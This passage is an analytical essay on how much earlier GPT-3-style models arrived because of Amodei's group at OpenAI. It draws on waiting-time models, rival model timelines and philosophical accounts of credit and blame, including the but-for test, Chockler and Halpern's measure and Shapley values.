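By early 2020, Google was closer to building a model like GPT-3 than any other company outside OpenAI. It had its own chips, software for splitting a dense model across hundreds of them, several years of experience with very large networks, and researchers who took it for granted that size mattered. It had already trained a single language model, Meena, for a month on a very large machine. It could also read the scaling studies that Baidu and OpenAI had published.

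Google seems not to have had a senior group that expected a much larger dense model to become generally capable and was prepared to spend most of a large budget on testing that. Shazeer wanted a trillion parameters, but designed his models to avoid the cost of a dense one. DeepMind accepted costs on that scale, but for work on games. T5 and Meena were language projects with money and chips, but they addressed narrower questions. Microsoft built the dense model closest in size to GPT-3, but by then it was also OpenAI's partner and main source of compute, so it had less need to build a much larger one by itself.

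Google was also slower than OpenAI to let the public try its models. It published its research freely, and in 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues promised to release their models, but an ordinary user could do very little with a network that predicted the next word of a news story. Meena could hold a conversation, but Google did not release it. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the paper.

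## How long the field would have waited without them

By early 2020 Google had nearly everything it needed to build a model like GPT-3, but it lacked senior people willing to bet on one. Without Amodei's group, somebody at Google or elsewhere would presumably have made the bet later. Guesses at the delay range from a few days to more than a decade, partly because people are estimating different things and partly because they disagree about how many companies would have tried.

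### A simple model of the wait

The steady-rate model of mathematical proofs also works for companies. If n groups could each decide to train a giant language model, independently and at a rate of r per year, the chance that none has acted after t years is e^(−nrt), and the average wait for the first is 1/(n × r) years. With r at 15 per cent a year, the results are:

| Groups that might try | Average wait | Chance of no attempt within 2 years | Chance of no attempt within 5 years |
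|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 years | 74% | 47% |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 55% | 22% |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 30% | 5% |

The 15 per cent rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. At 5 per cent, every average in the table would be three times as long.

Because the wait depends on n × r, a company with plenty of chips but no inclination to use them this way barely shortens it. Most of the dispute about delay is over how many groups were likely to try. Two people who agree about what Google owned in 2019 can still differ by five years in their estimates of the wait if one thinks Google Brain, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook were all fairly likely to try and the other thinks only one of them was.

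Someone who thinks one group and four are equally likely should expect an average wait of 4.2 years. The median wait would be only 2.1 years, because a few very long possible waits pull up the average. Estimates of "about four years" and "about two years" can therefore reflect the same opinion, if the first is an average and the second a median.

One of the model's two doubtful assumptions is that the groups decide independently. If managers at several companies shared Gwern's early doubts about scale, four groups would have behaved more like one.

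The other assumption is that the rate stays constant while chips get cheaper. If the rate instead starts at 15 per cent and doubles every two and a half years, the average wait falls from 6.7 years to 3.2 for one group and from 1.7 to 1.2 for four, so the gap between the two cases shrinks from five years to two. The chance that a single group would wait more than ten years drops from 22 per cent to well below 1 per cent. Anyone who argues for a very long delay therefore has to explain why nobody would have acted sooner as prices fell.

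### What the published estimates measure

In March 2023 Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, closed the offices it had provided for AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* (Pace and Habryka, 2023) gives the reasons, including Oliver Habryka's fear that people who worried about AI had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

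Commenters then tried to put a number on "quite large". The one who had pointed out that video games would keep graphics chips improving had taken it to mean 6 to 48 months, and asked whether Habryka really meant more than a decade. He or she thought that even if the safety community had given the field a ten-year head start, a world without that community would reach AGI less than 48 months after ours. Another, who was "very angry about what happened", put the speed-up at around five years in expectation (averaged over the possibilities). Someone, probably Habryka, replied that a decade in expectation was extreme and gave about a 3 per cent chance that the speed-up was more than a decade. Another commenter was surprised to see figures as low as five years, having supposed that people had 10 to 40 in mind.

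The waiting-time model allows a rough comparison of two of these answers. The first, an average wait of five years, implies a 14 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The second, a 3 per cent chance of waiting more than ten years, implies an average wait of just under three. At the illustrative rate of 15 per cent, the first answer corresponds to 1.3 groups and the second to 2.3, so the angry commenter and the person who wrote the reply may have disagreed by about one group.

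All these figures concern the arrival of AGI and the whole safety community, not just the five researchers in dispute. If none of the community's work delayed AGI, then a five-year speedup from the whole community would mean the five researchers sped it up by at most five years.

The most careful estimates of GPT-3's own effect come from Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, part of a study for the research institute Rethink Priorities. Cottier first estimated when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, using three methods:

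1. The average trend in training compute reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper.
2. Language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend. Allowing for an outlier of that size gave July 2020, 2 months after the paper.
3. A researcher who had trained large language models at a safety-focused laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

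Cottier weighted the three methods' estimates of 25, 2 and 12 months at 30, 50 and 20 per cent respectively, which gives a combined estimate of about 11 months. The stated 90 per cent range of 5 to 17 months excludes two of the three estimates, and Cottier admits it is probably too narrow. The choice of trend also matters a great deal, because GPT-3 was well above the average for its time but late by the pre-2018 trend in record-setting runs.

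An expected date can also differ from the counterfactual one, since people can be wrong about what their rivals are planning. Cottier therefore separately guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up language-model scaling at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 18 months. Cottier could not tell whether inside information, the paper or the excitement that followed it caused the speed-up.

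| Source | What the estimate removes | What comes later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI | Powerful AI | Perhaps a few days |
| Cottier | Knowledge of GPT-3 | Large language models at DeepMind and Google | 6 months |
| Researcher quoted by Cottier | GPT-3 | Other laboratories' turn to scale | About a year |
| The 2025 essay against Anthropic | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
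| Commenter on *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* | The safety community | AGI | About 5 years |

The delays get longer down the table largely because each estimate removes more from history than the one before. The five estimates don't contradict each other, but none covers the exact case in dispute, in which OpenAI keeps Sutskever, Radford, Altman and Microsoft's money but loses Amodei's group.

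### The models that followed GPT-3

Rivals' later models offer a check on these guesses. Between the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, at least eight organisations or partnerships announced language models of about GPT-3's size or larger:

| Announced | Model | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | PanGu-α, Huawei and partners | about 200 billion | 11 |
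| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA, Naver | 204 billion | 12 |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 Jumbo, AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 15 |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 17 |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | 19 |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, Baidu | 260 billion | 19 |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | 23 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | 24 |

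Judged by size alone, these models look more comparable than they were. Huawei trained PanGu-α with only about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, another part of the Rethink Priorities study, counts a model as GPT-3-like only if it is dense and took at least 10²³ operations to train, which excludes PanGu-α. Estimates of the compute used to train HyperCLOVA, a Korean model, differ by a factor of ten. Even so, companies in several countries had clearly built something similar to GPT-3 by the end of 2021.

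These models are compatible with Karen Hao's claim that rivals held back until ChatGPT, because she meant that nobody else put unqualified sums into scaling, and most of the models were cheap for the companies that built them. Cottier puts the typical training cost at between $1 million and $10 million. Naver had assets of about $13 billion, so even $10 million was less than a thousandth of them. Hao writes that Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu treated giant language models as an interesting addition to their research and did not suspend other projects for them. A company could train one such model to keep up with the field without believing that the next should be ten times larger.

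AI21 Labs fits Hao's description less well. The Israeli startup had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so the model was a large commitment for the company. Fifteen months before ChatGPT, AI21 offered customers access to the model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

Google is the hardest case to judge. Hao reports that its leaders did not take up Jeff Dean's proposal to pool compute from separate projects for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them. Yet in the meantime Google trained PaLM, which as of November 2022 was the most expensive language model publicly known. So Google's leaders seem to have let one group build a very large model while refusing to reorganise the company's research around a single one.

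So the later models refute a strong version of the claim, that no other company was prepared to train at this scale before ChatGPT, but they do little to weaken Hao's narrower version. They also provide little evidence about 2019, when there was no GPT-3 to follow.

### Why the gaps measure imitation

Every organisation in the table knew that GPT-3 worked, so a manager deciding whether to fund Gopher or OPT no longer had to wonder whether a model with more than a hundred billion parameters would be better than one with ten billion. The gaps therefore show how long imitation took. Without OpenAI's example, a company would have had to do the same engineering and also work out for itself that a model that large was worth building, so independent discovery would probably have taken at least as long. It could have been quicker only if GPT-3 had deterred a rival that was about to go first, and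 there is little sign of that.

According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind and Google seem to have been held up because they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 are useful and that the benefits of scale are predictable. For most other developers, the main obstacle was access to compute. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023) starts from the similarity between DeepMind and OpenAI, both funded by a large technology company. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, thought Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but was unsure whether such a model would have been a priority.

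Meta's OPT, an open attempt to reproduce GPT-3, shows that the work itself may take up little of the gap between a model and its replication. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days up to the end of training, and the paper came out about four months later. That accounts for less than seven of the 24 months between GPT-3 and OPT. During most of the rest, Meta's leaders were not interested. Hao describes researchers there assembling compute on their own initiative, while Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist, regarded pure scaling as a bludgeon that would soon reach its limits.

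Announcement dates can make the gap between labs look longer or shorter than it was. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not announce it for another year. In a passage that Cottier quotes, a senior OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out". The employee also described the pressure of waiting, since OpenAI would lose a lot if another group published first. At least one person at OpenAI evidently thought a rival might be close.

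Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put DeepMind 14 months behind, measured by when each lab's model finished training. That date is hard to reconcile with GeekWire's report that the Microsoft machine was ready within six months of the July 2019 deal, unless OpenAI began training before the machine was complete. The lag was probably between 7 and 14 months.

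Gopher is also the best available starting point for estimating how long the field would have waited without GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". If that push sped up Gopher by six months, DeepMind would have finished it around June 2021 without the push, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier's range for the speedup, 1 to 18 months, gives a wait of 8 to 25 months.

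Thirteen months is close to Cottier's estimate of 11, although the two calculations use mostly different evidence. But it applies only if GPT-3 alone was missing and everything else at OpenAI still happened, so that DeepMind still had GPT-2, the scaling laws and Irving's memo. Without Amodei's group, some or all of those would have been missing too, and DeepMind would have taken longer.

The rest of OpenAI would have shortened the delay. Its length depends as much on when the group leaves as on who belongs to it. If Amodei had left in the autumn of 2019, OpenAI's other leaders might have started with a smaller model and still built something like GPT-3 less than a year late. If he and his colleagues had left in the middle of 2018, there might have been no GPT-2 to persuade Microsoft to invest, and a delay of a year or two seems a reasonable guess.

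Published tools also saved latecomers time. Both Meta and AI21 used code from Nvidia's Megatron-LM to split their models across chips. Shevlane reports a graduate student's opinion that a high-school student with this code and enough money could train a model like GPT-2. Nvidia released the code in September 2019, before GPT-3, so it would have been available even if GPT-3 had never been built. But Nvidia based the Megatron model heavily on GPT-2, so the tools still drew partly on OpenAI's work.

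### Reasoning models

A later episode shows much faster imitation. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that has a program try things and strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model's accuracy on difficult mathematics rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, which gave companies a new way to turn compute into ability. OpenAI published graphs of the improvement but hid the model's full reasoning and did not explain how to reproduce the results.

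On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5. Their papers described similar methods, which rewarded the model largely for reaching correct final answers. Neither method relied on searching through a tree of possible next steps or on a second model that graded each step, two techniques that many outsiders had thought o1 used.

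DeepSeek and Moonshot thus look like a good example of a multiple with respect to each other, but they are another case of imitation with respect to OpenAI, because they already knew from o1 that the goal was reachable. Four months is again a lower limit on how long they would have taken alone. DeepSeek had some chance of getting there without help. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1, as part of a project on mathematics. But the press had reported rumours of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI since November 2023, so rivals may have had a hint almost a year before o1.

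Reasoning models are weak evidence about 2019, although they are sometimes taken as proof that no head start in AI matters for long. By 2024 a dozen or more companies were competing to build the best language model and watching each other's releases closely, so n in the waiting-time model was much larger. The work was also cheaper, because DeepSeek and Moonshot could start from language models they already had, while a company copying GPT-3 had to train a giant model from scratch.

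### Catching up after a delay

Even a firm estimate of how much later a model like GPT-3 would have arrived would not show how far behind AI would be today, because developers who start later can use better chips and methods. Meta's training run for OPT probably cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips did more computation per dollar. annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that postponing training leads to an "algorithmic overhang", in which better techniques accumulate unused and the next training run benefits from all of them at once.

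How much lost time a late-starting field could make up depends on why progress took as long as it did. The former hobbyist in the Lightcone thread argued that a late-starting world would need as many years as ours only if a surprisingly large part of progress had come from insights that each depended on the one before. They thought most progress had come from trying things and from architectures that suited the available hardware, so a late start would be followed by an even more shocking burst of progress. The same reasoning applies to the alternative history in which nobody talks about AGI.

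The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has estimated how much a recent delay at Anthropic will slow AI as a whole. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data, by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

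Both can be right. Six weeks is a lot to a company worried about its place in the race, and it matters for who gets there first. But the pause has little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous model, because Anthropic's research continues during it. The pause delays that date by only 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days, or about two to three days.

Other restrictions have much larger estimated effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to study a rule Amodei has proposed, which would make a company wait before using each new model for its own AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of compute companies may spend on making models more capable.

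| Restriction | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Put off one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Wait 60 days before using each new model for research | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

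The time lost by postponing a single run is mostly made up later. A wait that applies to every new AI model can delay progress by more than its own length, because each slower step holds back the next. The cap has the largest effect because it slows the research itself. These results come from models with very wide uncertainty, and they concern a period when AI does a growing share of AI research, which it did not do in 2019. But the difference between delaying one run and slowing research is useful for thinking about GPT-3.

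If a one-year wait for GPT-3 had shrunk in the same proportion as Anthropic's pause, AI would now be less than four weeks behind where it is. That estimate is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic has postponed a run that it knows how to do, while its own researchers and its competitors keep working on the same kind of model. In 2019 the field would have lacked the belief that such a run was worth doing, and much of the later work started from that belief. DeepMind would have had less reason to look for a better compute rule, and OpenAI could not have sold access to a model it had not built.

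The former hobbyist's guess that starting ten years late would set AI back less than four years is probably a better guide, since it concerns a delay in starting the research. At that ratio, a one-year wait for GPT-3 would leave AI less than five months behind today. The lag could be longer, mainly because of chips. Much of Nvidia's recent growth has come from companies building large language models, so a later GPT-3 would have delayed chip orders, and a latecomer in 2021 or 2022 might have found fewer chips for sale.

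## How to divide credit and blame among several possible discoverers

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about responsibility, because they use different rules for dividing it. Suppose everyone agreed that without Amodei's group, a model like GPT-3 would have arrived one year later. Some people would hold the group responsible only for that year. Others would divide the year among the group, Altman, Microsoft and the Google researchers who published the transformer. Still others would say that whoever builds something is responsible for it, however soon a rival would have done the same.

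### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, which lawyers also use, a party is responsible for the difference between what happened and what would have happened if that party had not acted. Any estimate of how much later a discovery would have come without a particular researcher applies this test, with the difference measured in time.

The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even without any one of its causes. Nuño Sempere (2019) discussed this problem in *Shapley values*. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so by this test each man's impact is zero and nobody is responsible for calculus.

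The same reasoning can excuse harm. Sempere imagines that ten people each copy GPT-2 and make it freely available, and that the first copy does all the damage. Each of them can truthfully say that the damage would have happened anyway.

The test can also assign too much responsibility. Suppose GPT-3 needed Radford's first model, Amodei's plan, Altman's fundraising and Microsoft's machine, and would have come a year later if any one of them had been missing. The test then assigns each of the four a full year of responsibility, or four years in total for one year of progress. It can still measure how much difference each party made, but the results can't be treated as shares of a total.

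In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit held that both still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To keep innocent bystanders out of the set, he limited it to the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. On this view, the ten people who copy GPT-2 do the damage together, and none of them is excused because the other nine did the same.

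Parfit also rejected the obvious fix of dividing the total equally. In another of his cases, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone, and a fifth person is ready to step in. An equal division credits each rescuer on the platform with 25 lives, which makes staying look better than saving ten. But the miners are saved either way, so leaving saves ten more people. For someone deciding what to do, the but-for comparison gives the right answer here.

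Parfit later withdrew his view of the shooting case. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. Other philosophers had already adopted his earlier view or soon did. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines what Parfit meant by that view and cites Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston, who disagreed about whether he was right. So a critic of Amodei's group who relies on Parfit is using a position he gave up, though his change of mind does not show that the position is false.

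### Counting the changes

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replaced the yes-or-no test with a number between 0 and 1. They count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the party in question. The party's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the six in the majority could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, it would be 1/501. Having more people ready to do the same thing reduces each one's responsibility but never removes it.

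These numbers are not shares either, because they don't add up to 1. They add up to 6 for the six voters in the close election and to 11/6 for the eleven in the landslide.

Discoveries are usually more like another of their examples, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy did not break the bottle, so his degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1/2 if we must imagine that Billy didn't throw for the outcome to depend on her. It is 1 if we can imagine that Suzy didn't throw and still assume that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. That means imagining that Billy throws with perfect aim and still misses, which Chockler and Halpern consider somewhat unreasonable. In Halpern's later *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy's degree also depends on which imagined situations the model allows.

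OpenAI's degree of responsibility for the arrival of a model like GPT-3 similarly depends on whether Google was about to train one. If it was, Google resembles Billy, and OpenAI's degree is at most 1/2. If Google had no intention of training one, OpenAI's degree is 1. The formula can't be used to determine which of these is true.

### Three laboratories and the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the parties to a project. If the parties join one at a time, each gets whatever it adds to the group already there. A party's Shapley value is the average of its additions over every possible joining order.

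An invented case shows how this works. By 2030 a certain result will be obvious to everyone. Working alone, laboratory A would reach it in 2024, six years early. B would reach it four years early and C two years early. A group is as fast as its fastest member, so the three together reach the result in 2024. The table shows how many years each laboratory adds in each order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
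|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The Shapley value assigns about 3.7 years to A, 1.7 to B and 0.7 to C, which add up to six before rounding. The but-for test assigns only two years to A, because B would have had the result in 2026, and none to B or C. The other four years are assigned to no one.

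The Shapley method divides each two-year gain equally among those who could have produced it. Only A could have brought the result forward from 2026 to 2024, so A gets those two years. A and B could each have brought it forward from 2028 to 2026, so they get a year each. Any of the three could have brought it forward from 2030 to 2028, so each gets two-thirds of a year.

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, A's degree of responsibility depends on how we describe the outcome. If B and C would certainly have gone ahead, A's degree of responsibility is 1 for the result existing in 2024, 1/2 for its existing by 2026 and 1/3 for its existing by 2028. OpenAI's responsibility for the date of GPT-3 could therefore be very different from its responsibility for the existence of giant language models.

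Sempere recommends the Shapley value because the shares always add up to the total, parties that contribute equally get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. It is the only rule that has these properties and also meets one more condition, about how shares in separate projects combine. Under this rule, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each of the ten people who copy GPT-2 gets a tenth of the blame for the damage.

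He also argues that people who each try to maximise their own but-for impact can do badly as a group. Suppose twenty people can work on one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or on separate projects worth 10 each. By the but-for test, each person's impact from joining the big project is 100, so they all join it and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley share of that project is only 5, so people who compare Shapley values choose the separate projects and produce 200.

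### Objections to the Shapley value

In other cases the Shapley value leads to worse decisions. A reader of Sempere's post described a donor with $5,000 to give to one of two projects. The first will save three lives, and somebody else will almost certainly fund it anyway. The second will save one life and has no other funder. The donor's Shapley share of the first project is 1.5 lives, so simply comparing shares favours it, even though the donor would almost certainly save more lives by funding the second. Parfit's objection to dividing the miners saved among their rescuers is the same. Another reader proposed treating people's firm commitments as part of the background, which in this example amounts to the but-for comparison.

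That suggests using the rules for different purposes. A researcher deciding in 2019 whether to help build GPT-3 needed to know what would happen if they refused. People now dividing credit for GPT-3 don't face that decision, and it matters more to them that the shares add up to 100%.

The Shapley value also assigns parties credit and blame for things they did not do. Laboratory B gets 1.7 years even if it had only just started work when A finished. Sempere accepts a similar result for a charity that promotes iodised salt. If another organisation would have taken its place, the charity gets half the credit, and the other half presumably goes to the organisation that never acted. This may be tolerable for credit but is harder to accept for blame, since few people would hold Google partly responsible for GPT-3 just because it could have built the model first.

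A further difficulty is deciding who counts as a party:

| Parties | A's share | Everyone else's share |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| A, and B and C as one company | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| A, B, C and a new laboratory as fast as B | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| A's researchers, A's funder, B and C | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The row that adds a new laboratory changes the facts, while the others describe the same world in different ways. In the last row, A needs both its researchers and its funder, so each gets 1.5 years. B's share rises to about 2.2 years, so A's researchers get less than B even though they beat it by two years.

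Sempere found the same effect in his own example, in which an Indian state vaccinates 30 per cent of its ten million people and a charity raises this to 35 per cent by sending reminders. If the government counts as one party, it and the charity each get credit for 250,000 of the extra 500,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit drops to about 45,000.

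For scaling, we would have to decide whether Google Brain and DeepMind were one party or two, and whether Amodei's group was its own party, five separate people or part of OpenAI. Without changing any facts, a critic could make the group's share larger by treating the rest of OpenAI as background, and a defender could make it smaller by listing every supplier, manager and engineer who was needed.

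### How science gives credit

Scientists usually assign credit by priority, which would give A all six years in the invented case and B and C nothing. Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that a scientist's property rights amount to "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the result. Hill and Stein quote this line at the start of *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025).

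The confidential protein records contain 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams independently finished the same structure before any of them had made it public. The first team to release its structure counted as the winner, and any others as "scooped". Because the losers had already finished the work, the structure would usually have become public only slightly later without the winner.

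Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the papers that beat them, or about 44 per cent of the pair's combined citations, so credit was shared more evenly than "winner takes all" suggests. Scooped projects were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published. Most of the citation gap arose because scooped papers appeared in less prestigious journals. Among papers in the same journal, the gap was only about 4 per cent.

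Citations therefore came fairly close to the equal split that the Shapley value would give two teams of the same speed. But the 822 structural biologists in one survey expected a much larger gap, predicting on average that a scooped paper would receive 59 per cent fewer citations. They also put the chance of losing a race after submitting a paper at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

Being scooped could hurt researchers more than it hurt their papers. Scooped teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and the loss was about twice as large for novices as for veterans. These figures come from one field, where a protein has a single correct structure and a second paper mainly confirms the first. Baidu and OpenAI published two years apart on questions that only partly overlapped, so the figures are a poor guide to their case.

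Reputation also affects the split. Hill and Stein found that when a well-known laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, it received 65 per cent of the pair's citations, but when the unknown laboratory won, it received only 46 per cent. Rosenfeld and colleagues published the joint formula for model size and data four months before OpenAI, which was much better known. Readers may mention OpenAI first partly because they had already heard of it.

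Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) described this pattern long before anyone measured it. Merton named it after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. He drew heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who said repeatedly that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton considered them good witnesses because they had benefited from the injustice they described.

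The effect appears in both independent discoveries and joint papers. One laureate admitted that when he did not recognise the names on a paper, he remembered the senior person thanked at the end for "advice and encouragement" and concluded that the work came from that person's laboratory. Some laureates kept their names off papers to protect younger colleagues, but readers may ignore a paper without a familiar name on it.

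Fame can also change how people see older work. Merton reports that when a junior author later does important work alone, readers think more highly of their part in earlier papers. Amodei now runs one of the best-known AI companies and is much more famous than Joel Hestness, who was first author on Baidu's study. People who read the papers of 2015 to 2020 today may therefore give Amodei more credit than readers did at the time.

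Names are no more reliable as a guide to who made a discovery first. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer", as quoted in LITFL's *Stephen Stigler*. His examples include the Pythagorean theorem and Halley's comet. Stigler credited the idea to Merton, so the name "Stigler's law" is another example. Researchers often speak of "Kaplan scaling laws", which shows whose paper they read but doesn't establish who first plotted such a relationship as a straight line on logarithmic axes.

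### Why blame may follow other rules

Credit in science depends little on what a discoverer expected. Amodei called his results at Baidu "beginner's luck", and nobody thinks he should lose credit for them because of it. Blame usually depends much more on what a person knew.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the average of the degrees of responsibility they might have, weighted by how likely each seemed to them before they acted. They give the example of ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

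In the example of the invented laboratories, suppose the outcome is that the result exists by 2028. A's degree of responsibility is 1/3 if B and C are real competitors and 1 if they are not. If A thinks, before starting, that there is a 75 per cent chance they are real competitors, its degree of blame is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1/2. If A were certain they were real competitors, its degree of blame would fall to 1/3, but not to zero.

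A can't lower its blame by believing whatever is convenient. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who kills a patient with a drug, unaware that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the danger was well documented. The blame for Amodei's group similarly depends on whether they had good grounds in 2019 for thinking that another company would soon build a similar model. They knew that Google had the chips and had trained large models, but they had much less evidence that its managers would pay for a language model a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

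Their concern about safety gives reasons to blame them both more and less. They had thought more than most researchers about how advanced AI might go wrong, so they could foresee more of any harm that comes. A Google engineer who enlarged a translation model without thinking about such risks would deserve less blame, even if the work sped up AI by the same amount. But the group also meant to reduce the danger, and Amodei wanted to delay the release of GPT-3. Whether they deserve more blame than other researchers depends on whether one gives more weight to foresight or to intention.

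Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they say moral judgments need. By their definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To decide whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed.

The group had fairly clear alternatives. OpenAI could have built a smaller model first or kept the scaling laws to itself. Amodei could have withdrawn his support when he found the provision that let Microsoft block a merger. Amodei could change what the company built, while a junior engineer who refused to work on GPT-3 would mostly have passed the job to someone else. The engineer bears almost no blame under the but-for test, but many people would still assign some blame to an engineer who believed the project was dangerous and helped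 anyway.

### Ten authors and one paper

Kaplan and colleagues included a statement of who did what in their 2020 paper, so it is a good place to try the rules on a team:

| Authors | Contribution according to the paper |
|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish | Led the research |
| Tom Henighan | Experiments with an older type of network |
| Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford | Fast software for training transformers |
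| Jeff Wu, Benjamin Chess, Alec Radford | Collections of text |
| Dario Amodei | "Provided guidance throughout the project" |

Kaplan and McCandlish are marked as equal contributors. Seven others supplied code, data or experiments.

Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, four of the ten authors, belong to the disputed group. If all ten were indispensable, each gets a tenth of the credit under the Shapley value, and the group gets 40 per cent. If credit goes only to those who led the research, the group gets all of it. If readers follow the habit of Merton's laureate, they remember the paper as coming from Amodei's team, although the description of his part takes up a single line.

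Replaceability can produce stranger results. Suppose that either Kaplan or McCandlish could have led the project alone, and that nobody could have done it without the software. The but-for test gives both leaders nothing. The Shapley value gives each leader a sixth of the credit and gives two-thirds to the people who wrote the software, counted as one party. Sempere gets the same numbers for a job with two qualified applicants, where the employer receives two-thirds of the value, and he concludes that much of a position's impact belongs to whoever created it. By that reasoning, much of the credit for this paper belongs to the people who provided the project's chips and salaries, most of whom the statement does not mention.

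A full Shapley calculation would need an estimate of what each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten authors could have achieved, and nobody has those estimates. The contribution statement is much more useful as a record of tasks than as a basis for assigning percentages of credit.

The contribution statement is vague about Amodei's role. "Guidance" could mean choosing the question, arranging the compute, or commenting on drafts. Hao's report that one of Amodei's teams was already looking for laws linking compute to performance makes a larger role plausible. But the statement is much stronger evidence for crediting Kaplan and McCandlish with the measurements than for crediting Amodei. It also doesn't cover who deserves credit or blame for GPT-3.

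### "Someone else would have done it"

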